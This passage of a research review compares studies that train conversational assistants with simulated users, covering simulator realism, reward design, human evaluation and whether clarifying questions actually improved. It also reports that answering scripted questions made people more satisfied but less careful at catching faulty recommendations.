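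How people rate assistants also matters, especially when the assistants ask questions. In Suh and colleagues' test, a clarifying question appeared next to another assistant's reply, which could be a complete draft. If the person picked the draft, the conversation continued from there and the person never answered the question. Wu and colleagues' participants stayed with one assistant and rated it after seeing what its questions led to. Their test was also longer, and the untrained model's ratings fell only after the sixth turn, which many of Suh and colleagues' conversations may not have reached.

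CollabLLM's training also included document writing, the task people then used it for, while Suh and colleagues trained on general chat. The starting models differ in size and family, but neither study shows whether that matters.

The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Suh and colleagues' interval includes a win rate of almost 55% for the basic role-player's assistant, and Wu and colleagues' figures are consistent with a small effect. A modest benefit from role-playing simulators would fit both. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to train assistants with both rewards and both kinds of simulator, then test them all on people in the same way, which neither study did.

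### An unconvincing customer, a useful partner

UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on real users' messages, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index of similarity to human customers, while GPT-4o-mini, which played CollabLLM's users, scored 72.1. Yet Suh and colleagues built their learned simulator in much the same way as UserLM, and training with it produced the better assistant.

The tasks could explain this. A simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions about orders and refunds, while a WildChat simulator learns from a one-line intent. Zhou and colleagues blame weak instruction-following for the specialised simulators' unusually low task success, and Suh and colleagues expect their own simulator to struggle with customer service for similar reasons. The two simulators also differ in size and starting point. UserLM-8B is smaller and was trained from a base model, whereas Suh and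 colleagues started from an instruction-tuned one.

The index may also measure the wrong things for this purpose. One of its six parts compares the simulator's ratings of the assistant with people's, which is irrelevant when separate judges provide the reward. That part doesn't explain the ranking, though, because without it UserLM-8B scores about 61 and GPT-4o-mini about 71.

Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real WildChat users on nine other measures. Simulators tended to train better assistants when their messages matched people's in meaning and length, and when they ended conversations at similar points. Matching people's capitalisation or average word length made no apparent difference. With so few simulators, some of these patterns could be coincidences.

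A learned simulator might help for reasons unrelated to how closely it resembles real users. Its messages might be more varied or harder to handle, or it might just expose the assistant to real users' language. The assistant trained on real conversations without a simulator did about as well on WildBench, which fits the last explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

Fine-tuned simulators aren't necessarily bad at playing customers, either. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training a simulator on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour improved several measures of its quality, with the largest gain in a customer-service likeness score. None of these studies scored Suh and colleagues' simulator on Zhou and colleagues' index, or trained a customer-service assistant with UserLM-8B and tested it on people, so the puzzle remains unsolved.

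### Did the questions get better?

Neither writing study answers this. Wu and colleagues measured satisfaction, engagement and time, and Suh and colleagues measured which reply people preferred. Suh and colleagues' paper, including its appendices, gives no count of clarifying questions, so training with their learned simulator may have made the assistant ask more questions, ask fewer or just write better. WildBench scores only a final reply, so its results can't show which of these happened. The assistant trained on single replies, which had no incentive to ask questions, matched the learned simulator's assistant on WildBench. Suh and colleagues have released their simulated conversations, so other researchers could count the questions in them.

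People can even become more satisfied while getting worse at catching mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before seeing a recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a faulty recommendation might let the person install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but miss their one-week deadline.

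People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a fault when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The recommendations did fit these people's stated preferences, so some of the extra satisfaction was justified. Because the questions were scripted, the experiment did not test training, but it shows why user satisfaction is weak evidence that a question was good.

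Researchers could ask people directly about the clarifying questions. In a survey, Zhou and colleagues asked customers whether the number of questions felt too low, about right or too high, and how much effort the questions took to answer.

The trial by Pranav M R and colleagues comes closest to measuring the questions themselves. They trained an image assistant with a role-playing simulator and rewarded it for uncovering hidden details. With real people, it got closer to the target picture than the untrained model did and asked fewer questions. The researchers preregistered their plan but later relaxed a time limit, which affected three participants.

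The advantage also appeared among rounds with the same number of answers. It was significant on all four measures of similarity after three to five answers, but on none after zero or one. This suggests that the improvement came from the exchange rather than from better guessing. The evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would provide, because people chose when to stop, and those who stopped early may have differed from those who continued.

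A role-playing simulator can therefore train an assistant to ask people more useful questions, at least when the reward depends on what the questions uncover. The trial didn't include a learned simulator, so it can't show whether one would have worked better. Participants could look at the target picture throughout, which made their intent unusually stable. Both assistants had to ask a question on every turn until the person stopped, so the trial tested their choice of questions but not their ability to decide when a question was needed.
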